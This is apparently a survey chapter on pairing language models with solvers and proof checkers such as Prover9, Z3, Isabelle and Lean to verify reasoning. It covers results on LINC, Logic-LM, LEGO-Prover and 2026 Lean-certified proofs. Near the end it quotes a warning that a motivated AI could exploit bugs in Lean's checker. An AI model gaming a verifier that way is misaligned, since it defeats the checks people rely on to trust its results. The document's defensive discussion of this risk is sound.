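Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, call their method PRoSFI. The model reasons in English and then writes a structured summary. Each entry gives a step's label, the premises it uses (at most four), its conclusion as a formula, and the rule that justifies it. A prover then checks whether each conclusion follows from its listed premises. The model never has to write a formal proof, which small models do badly. The reward is:

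- 1.0 if the answer is correct and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right
- 0 otherwise.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic puzzles with everyday stories. "Sound" in the table means the answer was correct and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the reasoning valid. The "extra" problems were harder than any in training.

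| Reward | Correct, hard | Sound, hard | Correct, extra | Sound, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Full proofs in Lean | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

When the model was rewarded only for its answer, about three-quarters of its correct answers on hard problems had flawed reasoning. PRoSFI cut this to under a fifth with no loss of accuracy. The soundness figures depend on the judge, and Chen and colleagues checked only ten of its verdicts for each of two methods. They agreed with it on the answer-only model and found it slightly too strict on the PRoSFI model. A full reward does not guarantee sound reasoning, because the summary may leave out part of the English argument.

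PRoSFI gives one reward to the whole solution, so a valid step that contributes nothing gets the same reward as an essential one. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes PROOF-R1, a system that rewards individual steps. For each step, a solver tests whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the conclusion joins a pool of verified statements that later steps may cite. The program also checks that the step correctly applies the rule it names and does more than repeat an earlier statement.

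In one problem, Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. He has no raw talent, so he must be dedicated. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B concluded that he is not dedicated and used this to argue that he stays humble. PROOF-R1's checks reject the first step, and also the second because it relies on the first.

The program decides which steps deserve credit for a correct answer by tracing the citations backward from that answer. Steps that the trace doesn't reach can get credit for being valid, but not for the answer. This addresses detours like the one text-davinci-003 took with Alex.

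Training Qwen2.5-7B this way raised the share of steps that follow from their premises only slightly, from 67.6% to 70.2%. The share that also correctly apply the rule they name rose from 18.9% to 41.2%. Much of the improvement was therefore in labelling the inference. The stronger Qwen3-8B reached 96.6% and 94.4% on these two measures, 1.4 and 5.1 points above the best competing methods.

Removing either part of the reward made Qwen3-8B worse on hard problems. Without the step checks, the share of steps that correctly applied their rule fell from 90.2% to 57.7%. Without the backward trace, that share fell to 85.7%, and answer accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 89.6%. The training also carried over to FOLIO, where the rule-based share rose from 38.9% to 59.7% on a test of only 51 problems.

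Zhang and colleagues report that PROOF-R1 beats PRoSFI on these step checks, but the comparison is uncertain. They had to write their own version of PRoSFI because its code was not public. On hard ProverQA problems with Qwen2.5-7B, no method they tested exceeded 45% accuracy, while Chen and colleagues had reported 93% for PRoSFI with the same model. The set-ups differed in several ways. For example, Chen and colleagues had left out the third answer option, "uncertain".

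The verdicts look reliable. Zhang and colleagues repeated the checks with a second solver, which agreed with the first on all 30,934 steps that both could decide. But in both systems the model receives every premise already written as a formula, so neither experiment tests the translation from English, which LogicGuide's guarantee did not cover.

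## LINC and Logic-LM: the model translates and a solver deduces

With LogicGuide, the model still chose each inference from the prover's list. In LINC and Logic-LM, also from 2023, the language model only translates the problem into a formal language, and a solver does the deduction. The model therefore can't make invalid or useless inferences. The remaining risk is that its translation changes the problem's meaning.

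### From English to Prover9

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, used first-order logic and a theorem prover called Prover9. The method has three stages:

1. The language model translates every premise and the conclusion into formulas.
2. Prover9 returns "True" if the premises imply the conclusion, "False" if they imply its opposite, and "Uncertain" if they imply neither. Malformed formulas produce an error instead.
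3. The program repeats this for ten sampled translations and takes the most common answer.

One FOLIO problem asks whether Harry is smarter than before. According to the premises, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, a person who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and Harry read the book "Walden" by Henry Thoreau. GPT-4 translated them as follows, where `&` means "and" and `->` means "implies":

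- `all x. all y. (Person(x) & Reads(x, y) & Book(y) -> Gains(x, Knowledge))`
- `all x. (Gains(x, Knowledge) -> Smarter(x))`
- `Reads(Harry, Walden)`

The correct answer is "True", but Prover9 returned "Uncertain". The first rule applies only to people, and no formula states that Harry is a person. The English doesn't state it either, because any reader would assume it. The translation also omits that Walden is a book, which the English does state. With `Person(Harry)` and `Book(Walden)` added, the proof takes two steps. Each formula looks like a reasonable translation of its sentence, and the missing facts only become apparent when Prover9 tries to combine the formulas.

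### What the solver added

Olausson and colleagues started with 204 FOLIO problems and dropped 22 with errors. In eight of these, the dataset's formulas did not lead to its label. The other 14 had unbalanced parentheses or different numbers of formulas and premises. From ProofWriter they drew 360 problems, 20 for each combination of label and proof depth (0 to 5), so guessing would score about 33%. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters.

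On FOLIO, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 62.6% with LINC, compared with 54.9% for the best method without a prover, a gain of about 14 problems. StarCoder+ gained more, rising from 41.8% to 56.0%. GPT-4 did not gain, scoring 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

The gains on ProofWriter were much larger. With LINC, gpt-3.5-turbo reached 96.4% and was nearly perfect at every proof depth, whereas with chain of thought it did no better than guessing on proofs deeper than one step. GPT-4 reached 98.3% with LINC, 26 points above its chain-of-thought score. Proof depth has little effect on the model's task in LINC, because translating a rule takes the same work whether the proof is short or long.

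The set-up probably favoured LINC on ProofWriter. All eight worked examples in the prompts came from FOLIO, where problems average 5.3 premises, while the ProofWriter problems average 18.8. A model reasoning in English therefore had to ignore far more irrelevant statements than its examples had contained, whereas Prover9 handles such statements without difficulty.

LINC's gain came from the solver rather than from writing formulas, which could have helped by making the model state the problem more precisely. Olausson and colleagues tested this by having the models write formulas and then answer the question themselves, without Prover9. This baseline, called Scratchpad, did not clearly improve on answering directly. On FOLIO, StarCoder+ did no better with it than a program that always answers "Uncertain".

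### Different methods, different mistakes

LINC's translations failed in three main ways. Some left out unstated facts, as with Harry. Others lost stated information through the choice of symbols. For example, GPT-4 translated "Nazi German politician" as the single property `NaziGermanPolitician`, from which Prover9 could not infer that the man was German. gpt-3.5-turbo wrote `FourSides` in one formula and `FourSided` in another, so Prover9 could not prove that all squares are shapes.

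The third kind of failure was bad syntax, which affected 24% of gpt-3.5-turbo's translations and 13% of GPT-4's. The most common error was using one symbol in two roles. In a problem about students' holidays, `Summer(x)` meant that a year has a summer, while `Loves(x, Summer)` treated summer as something a student can love. Voting helps with such errors because the other translations can still give the right answer when a few fail to run. LINC's accuracy on FOLIO generally rose with the number of samples, while chain of thought's did not. But the failures were concentrated in certain problems, and for two of them none of GPT-4's translations ran.

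Olausson and colleagues also found three kinds of failure in GPT-4's chains of thought:

- The answer didn't match the reasoning. GPT-4 found no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then answered "False" instead of "Uncertain".
- The model made an invalid inference. Students with an F1 visa must apply for permission to work, and Mike, an international student, must apply for it. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, which reverses the rule.
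- The model missed a complicated proof. One problem requires assuming that a Greyhound is a Boeing 707 and deriving a contradiction. None of GPT-4's ten attempts began that way.

The two methods had similar accuracy with GPT-4 on FOLIO but differed in precision and recall. In the table, precision is the share of "True" and "False" answers that were correct. Recall is the share of true and false conclusions that the method labelled correctly.

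| Method | Answered "Uncertain" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 57% | 93% | 60% |
| Chain of thought | 41% | 81% | 75% |

LINC gave fewer definite answers, but they were more reliable, because its translations usually failed by losing information. Removing a premise can make a provable conclusion unprovable, but never the reverse, so these failures lead to "Uncertain" rather than to a false proof. A translation that changes the meaning can produce a false proof. Olausson and colleagues found very few such translations from GPT-4 and a couple from gpt-3.5-turbo, but they report no precision figures for gpt-3.5-turbo.

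The two methods also often failed on different problems. Only LINC failed on 29 of the 182 problems, only chain of thought failed on 24, and both failed on 21. Olausson and colleagues judged that 16 of the shared failures came from ambiguous or faulty problems. A program that always picked the better method for each problem would have scored 88%, although the experiment doesn't show how to build one.

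### Logic-LM: several solvers and a repair loop

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) developed a similar system, *Logic-LM*, at about the same time, but matched the solver to the type of problem. They used Pyke, which chains simple rules together, for PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, and Prover9 for FOLIO. They used a constraint solver for the ordering puzzles in LogicalDeduction, and Z3, a more general solver from Microsoft, for the analytical law school admission test questions in AR-LSAT. They assigned the solvers in advance, so the model did not have to choose.

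The model does little of the reasoning in the ordering puzzles. In one, five books stand on a shelf, with the blue book to the right of the yellow one. The model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes `blue_book > yellow_book`. It translates the other clues in the same way, and the solver then searches for positions that satisfy all the clues.

If the formulas didn't run, the system used the model's chain of thought instead. The table gives the results without the repair loop.

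| Dataset | gpt-3.5-turbo, chain of thought | gpt-3.5-turbo, Logic-LM | text-davinci-003, chain of thought | text-davinci-003, Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 67.80% | 61.00% | 83.00% | 85.00% |
| ProofWriter | 49.17% | 58.33% | 48.33% | 71.45% |
| FOLIO | 57.35% | 62.74% | 57.84% | 61.27% |
| LogicalDeduction | 42.33% | 65.67% | 48.33% | 62.00% |
| AR-LSAT | 17.31% | 26.41% | 22.51% | 25.54% |

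On average, Logic-LM raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 46.8% to 54.8% and text-davinci-003's from 52.0% to 61.1%. The 18.4% improvement over chain of thought in the paper's abstract is a relative gain. The AR-LSAT scores are weak evidence about the solver, because only 11.3% of text-davinci-003's formulas ran and the other answers came from chain of thought. Guessing on this dataset would give about 20% accuracy.

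Logic-LM was less accurate than chain of thought on PrOntoQA with both gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 98.79% with chain of thought and 83.20% with Logic-LM. All of GPT-4's formulas ran on this dataset, so about one answer in six was wrong without any error message.

When the solver returns an error message, the repair loop sends it to the model with the faulty formulas and examples of common errors and their corrections. The model rewrites the formulas, and the loop repeats until they run or the program reaches its limit on attempts. On FOLIO, repair raised the share of text-davinci-003's formulas that ran from 66.7% to 84.3%, and accuracy on the problems whose formulas ran from 61.8% to 64.3%.

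These figures imply that the solver's correct answers rose from 41% to 54% of all problems, while wrong answers from formulas that ran rose from 25% to 30%. Repair turned many visible failures into correct answers, but it also turned some into wrong answers that came with no warning. With further rounds of repair, more formulas ran, but accuracy levelled off.

### Why a solver can't report a mistranslation

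A solver receives only the formulas, so it can detect a missing bracket but can't compare a formula with the English sentence. *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (2024) distinguishes syntax errors, which break the rules of the formal language, from semantic errors, which give the formula the wrong meaning. Many semantic errors leave the formula well formed. A model has to avoid both kinds of error to use a solver successfully.

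In one ordering puzzle, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint `Dan > Eve`. The constraint is well-formed, and the solver can satisfy it without reporting a problem. In the FOLIO problem about wild turkeys, GPT-4 wrote `WildTurkey(eastern)`, which treats "eastern" as the name of an individual turkey instead of a type. This formula is also well-formed, but it doesn't connect properly with the others.

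Pan and colleagues suggest adding a module that scores how well a formula captures the problem. Olausson and colleagues suggest having the model translate its formulas back into English so that the program can compare the result with the original. Either approach could catch the reversed constraint. But both require a judgement about meaning, and a language model making that judgement could again accept an incorrect formula.

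### How much depends on the solver

Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested how much the results depend on the solver. They gave four language models the same problems and one worked example, and changed only the solver and its formal language. The system had no repair loop and gave no answer if the formulas didn't run. The results below are for gpt-3.5-turbo, and the figures in brackets are the share of formulas that ran. The ProofWriter problems are those that allow "Unknown" as an answer.

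| Dataset | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 82.9% (84.8%) | 87.0% (90.7%) | 53.3% (62.8%) |
| PrOntoQA | 93.5% (95.5%) | 63.5% (85.5%) | 72.5% (99.5%) |
| FOLIO | 24.5% (29.0%) | 40.0% (61.0%) | Not possible |

Pyke couldn't handle FOLIO because Pyke has no built-in way to express "either A or B, but not both". On PrOntoQA, almost all the Pyke formulas ran, but more than a quarter of them led to the wrong answer. With Z3, nearly every formula that ran led to the right answer. The choice of formal language therefore affects both how often the formulas run and how often a mistranslation goes unnoticed.

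Lam and colleagues put the variation between solvers at up to 50%. The largest gap for gpt-3.5-turbo was 42 points, on the version of ProofWriter that treats unprovable statements as false, where it scored 94% with Prover9 and 52% with Pyke. On the same version, Gemini 1.0 Pro had a 63-point gap between Z3 and Pyke. No solver was best for every model. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o did best with Prover9 and Gemini with Z3.

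The choice of solver helps explain why gpt-3.5-turbo scored 96.4% on ProofWriter with LINC but 58.33% with Logic-LM. LINC used Prover9 and Logic-LM used Pyke, and Lam and colleagues found a gap of about 34 points between these two solvers on similar problems. On FOLIO, where both systems used Prover9, their scores were almost the same. The comparison between the systems is rough because LINC also took a vote over ten translations and the test problems differed.

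Model updates can also break a working pipeline. When Lam and colleagues reran SatLM, an earlier system that uses Z3, GPT-3.5 kept leaving out the closing bracket after `ForAll`, and the share of ProofWriter formulas that ran fell from 99% to 20%. They corrected this error automatically in their own experiments, so it does not affect the Z3 results above.

### Checking written reasoning with a prover

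LINC and Logic-LM produce an answer without using the model's reasoning. A prover can also check reasoning that a model has already written, if another model translates the steps. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MATP, a system that does this. GPT-4o translates the premises, reasoning steps and conclusion in a single pass, which helps it use the same symbols throughout. A script then converts the formulas into a standard format, and the theorem prover Vampire tests them.

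Vampire proves that a statement follows from the premises by adding the statement's negation to them and deriving a contradiction. MATP uses this to label each step "True" if the premises imply it, "False" if they imply its negation, and "Unknown" otherwise. MATP tests every step against the problem's original premises, whereas Natural Program tests a step against the lines that step cites. A step that follows from an earlier error therefore passes only if the original premises also imply it.

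True steps may not form a proof. MATP goes through them in order, keeps each one that doesn't already follow from those it has kept, and checks whether the kept steps settle the conclusion without the original premises. If they don't, the chain is missing something the proof needs. Correct answers then fall into four groups, depending on whether every step is true and whether the true steps form a proof.

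Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from ten models to 1,083 problems from ProofWriter, FOLIO and an extended version of PrOntoQA. On one ProofWriter problem, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both gave the correct answer, but only GPT-4o's reasoning supported it. Two of GPT-3.5-Turbo's steps introduced information the premises didn't support, and another contradicted the premises. Its true steps didn't prove the answer.

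In another problem, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to test the statement that Fiona is not big. Every step it wrote was true, but the steps led to the conclusion that Anne is big, so its answer was correct only by coincidence. Zheng and colleagues report that the model often used irrelevant premises and so gave weak justifications for correct answers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave fully valid reasoning in over 96% of its solutions to the PrOntoQA problems.

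To measure MATP's accuracy, the researchers labelled every step in 600 solutions by hand. The scores are macro-F1 over the three labels.

| Dataset | MATP | GPT-4o, prompted | DeepSeek-R1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, extended | 94.3% | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| ProofWriter | 91.2% | 49.4% | 42.4% |
| FOLIO | 84.4% | 45.2% | 37.6% |

The prompted models often rejected correct steps that combined several premises, and they confused "False" with "Unknown". In a separate test with 200 chains, three-quarters of which contained planted flaws, MATP classified 99% correctly, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81% for GPT-4o. These chains came from PrOntoQA's simple template sentences, which are easy to translate.

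MATP also used the answer key, which a working pipeline wouldn't have. If the formulas gave a verdict on the conclusion that contradicted the official label, GPT-4o translated the problem again, up to three attempts. If no attempt succeeded, MATP counted the solution as one it couldn't analyse. This happened to about 1% of the solutions on the two simpler datasets and 32% on FOLIO. Without the key, MATP would have to accept many of those translations.

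Most of the failures came from translation. In one FOLIO problem, GPT-4o translated "either a plant or an animal" in a way that allowed both, although the prompt warned against this. In another, it recorded that BtoB 4u had performed a song but left out that the group was a boy band, which the conclusion depended on. Showing GPT-4o its failed translation before it tried again didn't help. For GPT-4o's own solutions on FOLIO, there were 118 failures with this feedback and 116 without it.

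A translation can also match the answer key but misrepresent a step. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet, which is trivially true. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", which the premises didn't support, so MATP wrongly marked the step "Unknown".

### Z3 as an aid to human review

*When the Chain Breaks* applies a similar check to much longer reasoning, in a tool called ReasonDiag. A language model translates each step and its premises into code for Z3, which tests whether the step follows from the premises. The tool also searches the web for evidence about factual claims. It shows suspected errors in a diagram of the reasoning for a person to review.

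The researchers tested ReasonDiag on 13 long solutions containing 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80% of the errors, while GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%. But only 31% of the sentences ReasonDiag flagged were wrong, compared with 43% for GPT-5. One cause of the false alarms is that a step fails the Z3 test if it relies on even a small unstated assumption, which is the problem LINC had with Harry. The web search also adds false alarms, because ReasonDiag flags a factual claim when it finds no evidence either way. The figures combine both checks, so they don't show how many false alarms came from Z3.

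The designers accepted this trade-off because dismissing a false alarm takes less effort than searching a long solution for a missed error. In one trial, a mathematics student used the diagram to trace a wrong answer back through a 97-step calculation. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands in a subtraction, but it did not reduce the thousands digit.

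## LEGO-Prover: GPT-3.5 writes proofs that Isabelle checks

In LINC and Logic-LM, the model translated the problem and a solver found the proof. Automatic solvers struggle with the longer proofs common in mathematics, so another line of work had the model write the proof and a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs, such as Lean) check it. *LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and the proof assistant Isabelle.

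The paper calls its model ChatGPT. According to a footnote, each call went to one of five versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, chosen at random, including 0301 and 0613.

### From an English proof to an Isabelle file

The system starts with a problem and its proof in English, and a formal statement of the theorem in Isabelle's language. GPT-3.5 therefore doesn't have to formalise the problem or come up with the main idea. People wrote the English proofs in one set of experiments, and GPT-4 did in another.

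One of the paper's examples is a contest problem that asks for the least possible value of (xy − 1)² + (x + y)², where x and y are real numbers. The answer is 1. The English proof multiplies the expression out to x² + y² + x²y² + 1, observes that squares are never negative, and notes that x = y = 0 gives exactly 1. The system then works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites the proof as four numbered steps and requests lemmas (smaller theorems) that might help, such as 0 ≤ a².
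2. The program uses the requests and the theorem to search a library of lemmas that Isabelle has already verified, and retrieves six of them. One is an identity for (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)².
3. GPT-3.5 receives all this and writes a complete Isabelle file. In this case, it first proved that x² + y² ≥ 2xy and then used that lemma in the main proof, although the English proof doesn't mention it.
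4. Isabelle checks the file. Where a line fails, the program tries 11 standard proof commands and Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls automatic provers to fill small gaps.
5. The program adds the verified lemmas to the library and puts the statements of failed ones on the list of requests.

LEGO-Prover rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or `oops`, two Isabelle commands that let an author leave a proof unfinished. It also requires the file to contain the original formal statement, so proving an easier theorem doesn't count.

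### Growing the library

Most lemmas written for one problem are too specific to help with another. A second component, the evolver, therefore runs alongside the prover, with eight evolver processes for every three prover processes. It tries to prove the requested lemmas and asks GPT-3.5 to adapt existing ones. A worked example in the prompt starts from the fact that dividing n by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, and generalizes it to any positive divisor d, with a remainder from 0 to d − 1.

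GPT-3.5 could write false lemmas. In one example, it received the cross-multiplication rule that if a/b = c/d, then ad = bc. It added the assumptions a = xb and c = yd and wrongly concluded that xd = yb. If a = b = 1, c = d = 2 and x = y = 1, all the assumptions hold, but xd is 2 and yb is 1. Isabelle's check keeps this lemma out of the library because it has no valid proof.

The library grew to 22,532 lemmas. About 11% came from the prover, 38% from solving requests and 51% from adapting existing lemmas.

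### Results on miniF2F

Wang, Xin and colleagues tested LEGO-Prover on *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021), a benchmark of 488 formal problem statements split equally between validation and test sets. The problems range from school algebra to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Geometry and combinatorics are underrepresented because some proof assistants can't express them easily.

The system made up to 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if Isabelle accepted any attempt. The table also includes two earlier systems that turn English proofs into Isabelle proofs. Draft, Sketch, and Prove used OpenAI's Codex model, and Subgoal-Learning used ChatGPT.

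| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove | 42.6% | 39.3% |
| Subgoal-Learning | 48.0% | 45.5% |
| LEGO-Prover, English proofs by GPT-4 | 52.4% | 45.5% |
| LEGO-Prover, English proofs by people | 55.3% | 50.0% |

To measure the library's contribution, Wang, Xin and colleagues removed it, along with the evolver, and reran the validation set with human proofs. After 50 attempts per problem, the system had solved 50.4% of problems with the library and 47.1% without it. After 100 attempts, it had solved 55.3% with the library and 50.4% without it, a difference of 12 problems.

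The version without a library thus needed 100 attempts to do about as well as the full system did in 50. But the full system also made the evolver's calls to GPT-3.5, which aren't counted as attempts.

### Whether the lemmas were reused

The paper attributes the gain to reusable lemmas. Of the 135 validation problems solved with human proofs, 24% used retrieved lemmas, about half by copying them and half by imitating them. One problem solved by copying comes down to showing that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for positive x, which is exactly what the retrieved lemma states. A lemma this specific is unlikely to help with many other problems.

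In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) found almost no reuse of lemmas. They ran LEGO-Prover with five newer models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. Across these models, 346 retrieved lemmas appeared by name in a successful proof, but only four appeared in more than one. The same pattern appears in the logs from the original GPT-3.5 experiments.

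The LEGO-Prover paper also compares its system with the simpler Draft, Sketch, and Prove using equal computation. A full run of LEGO-Prover used roughly 5 to 16 times as much computation, so it was stopped once it had used as much as the simpler system.

| Model | Share of test set used | LEGO-Prover, full run | LEGO-Prover, equal budget | Draft, Sketch, and Prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 23.1% |
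| o3-mini | 10% | 27.8% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 30.6% | 15.3% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 25.8% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 29.0% | 15.7% | 8.2% |

With equal computation, LEGO-Prover clearly outperformed the simpler system only with Llama. Stopping LEGO-Prover early to match the simpler system is a harsh test, because the library has less time to grow. It would have been fairer to give the simpler system as much computation as a full LEGO-Prover run. Even so, the original logs contain no lemma reuse, so extra computation is a more likely explanation for the 2023 gain than a store of general lemmas.

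### Why an unreliable writer is good enough

A model that writes a correct proof only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of producing at least one in 100 independent attempts. The same arithmetic hurt LEAP, because a wider search gave its checker more chances to approve something wrong. Isabelle rejects the wrong attempts, so they use time and money but don't end up in the result. The correct proof also doesn't have to be the most common output, as majority voting would require.

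In Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, Isabelle accepted 189 of 57,419 attempts, or about one in 300. The rate is so low partly because the program keeps retrying unsolved problems, some of which the model may be unable to solve.

A stronger model still makes a big difference. In *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving*, Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo on the miniF2F test set, using Lean instead of Isabelle. Their system, COPRA, prompts the model for one proof command at a time and runs it in Lean. If the command fails, COPRA includes the error message in the next prompt. If the search gets stuck, it backtracks and tries another route.

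One example is the theorem that if x is even, so is x × x. The model first tried to substitute the fact that x has remainder 0 when divided by 2. Lean returned an error because that remainder didn't appear in the goal. After another failed command, the model rewrote the goal in terms of the remainder of x, and the substitution then worked.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a whole proof | 2.8% | 13.52% |
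| COPRA, up to 60 model calls | 9.02% | 26.63% |

With COPRA, GPT-4-turbo proved about three times as many theorems as GPT-3.5, although Lean checked both models' proofs in the same way. Thakur and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-3.5's difficulty in following the required output format. They also had GPT-4-turbo write whole proofs, allowing as many attempts as COPRA had made model calls, and it solved only 15.98% of the theorems. The error messages and search were therefore more useful than repeated attempts without feedback.

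GPT-3.5's 9.02% here in Lean is not comparable to its 50.0% in LEGO-Prover. LEGO-Prover worked from human proofs, made 100 attempts at each problem, and could use Sledgehammer, which had no equivalent in Lean.

### What acceptance guarantees

In Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that Lean translates a proof "right down to the bare-bones axioms of mathematics" and checks it at that level. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from those axioms, provided the checking program has no bugs. This holds regardless of who or what wrote the proof, or how many earlier versions failed. The guarantee is much stronger than that of the 2025 Olympiad pipeline, in which a language model graded proofs written in ordinary language.

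The guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may differ from what someone meant. The contest problem above asks for a least value, but its formal statement says only that

1 ≤ (xy − 1)² + (x + y)².

The formal statement doesn't require that the expression ever equal 1. Isabelle would also accept a proof of the same statement with 0 in place of 1, even though 0 is not the least value. The English proof shows that the expression equals 1 when x and y are zero, but the formal proof doesn't need that step.

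The Lean version of the benchmark also has mismatches between its formal and English statements. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found them in more than half the problems. They tested complete pipelines, which translate the English problem into Lean before proving it, and the best accuracy rose from 40% to 70% after they corrected the statements. LEGO-Prover took its formal statements from the dataset, so GPT-3.5 couldn't mistranslate the question, but any mistake in the dataset would have carried over into the result.

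### Computer-checked proofs in late 2026

By November 2026, AI systems were using the same division of labour to solve famous open problems. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes a proof that the company obtained with its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it.

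The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if such a polynomial's value varies at all, flipping some single variable must change it by at least a minimum amount on average. That minimum depends on the polynomial's degree and on how much its value varies, but not on the number of variables. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs.

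Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, did not yet understand the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). He cites the Lean certificate and human experts' review of the argument as reasons to believe it. Four of those experts had also written an exposition for other researchers.

Two weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic models had produced it, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library.) They checked four things:

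- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

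The first and third checks deal with the problem seen in miniF2F, where a valid proof may establish something other than the intended theorem. They were easier here because the Riemann hypothesis already had a carefully reviewed formal statement, which new theorems and problems in everyday language usually lack.

The fourth check addresses possible bugs in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs in Lean's core had allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. He adds that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed a retraction, but none with them had. The checkers used on the Riemann proof included two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. They ran on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious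 code in the original files couldn't affect them.

Certifying the proof does not explain it. Aaronson expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the proof's ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.
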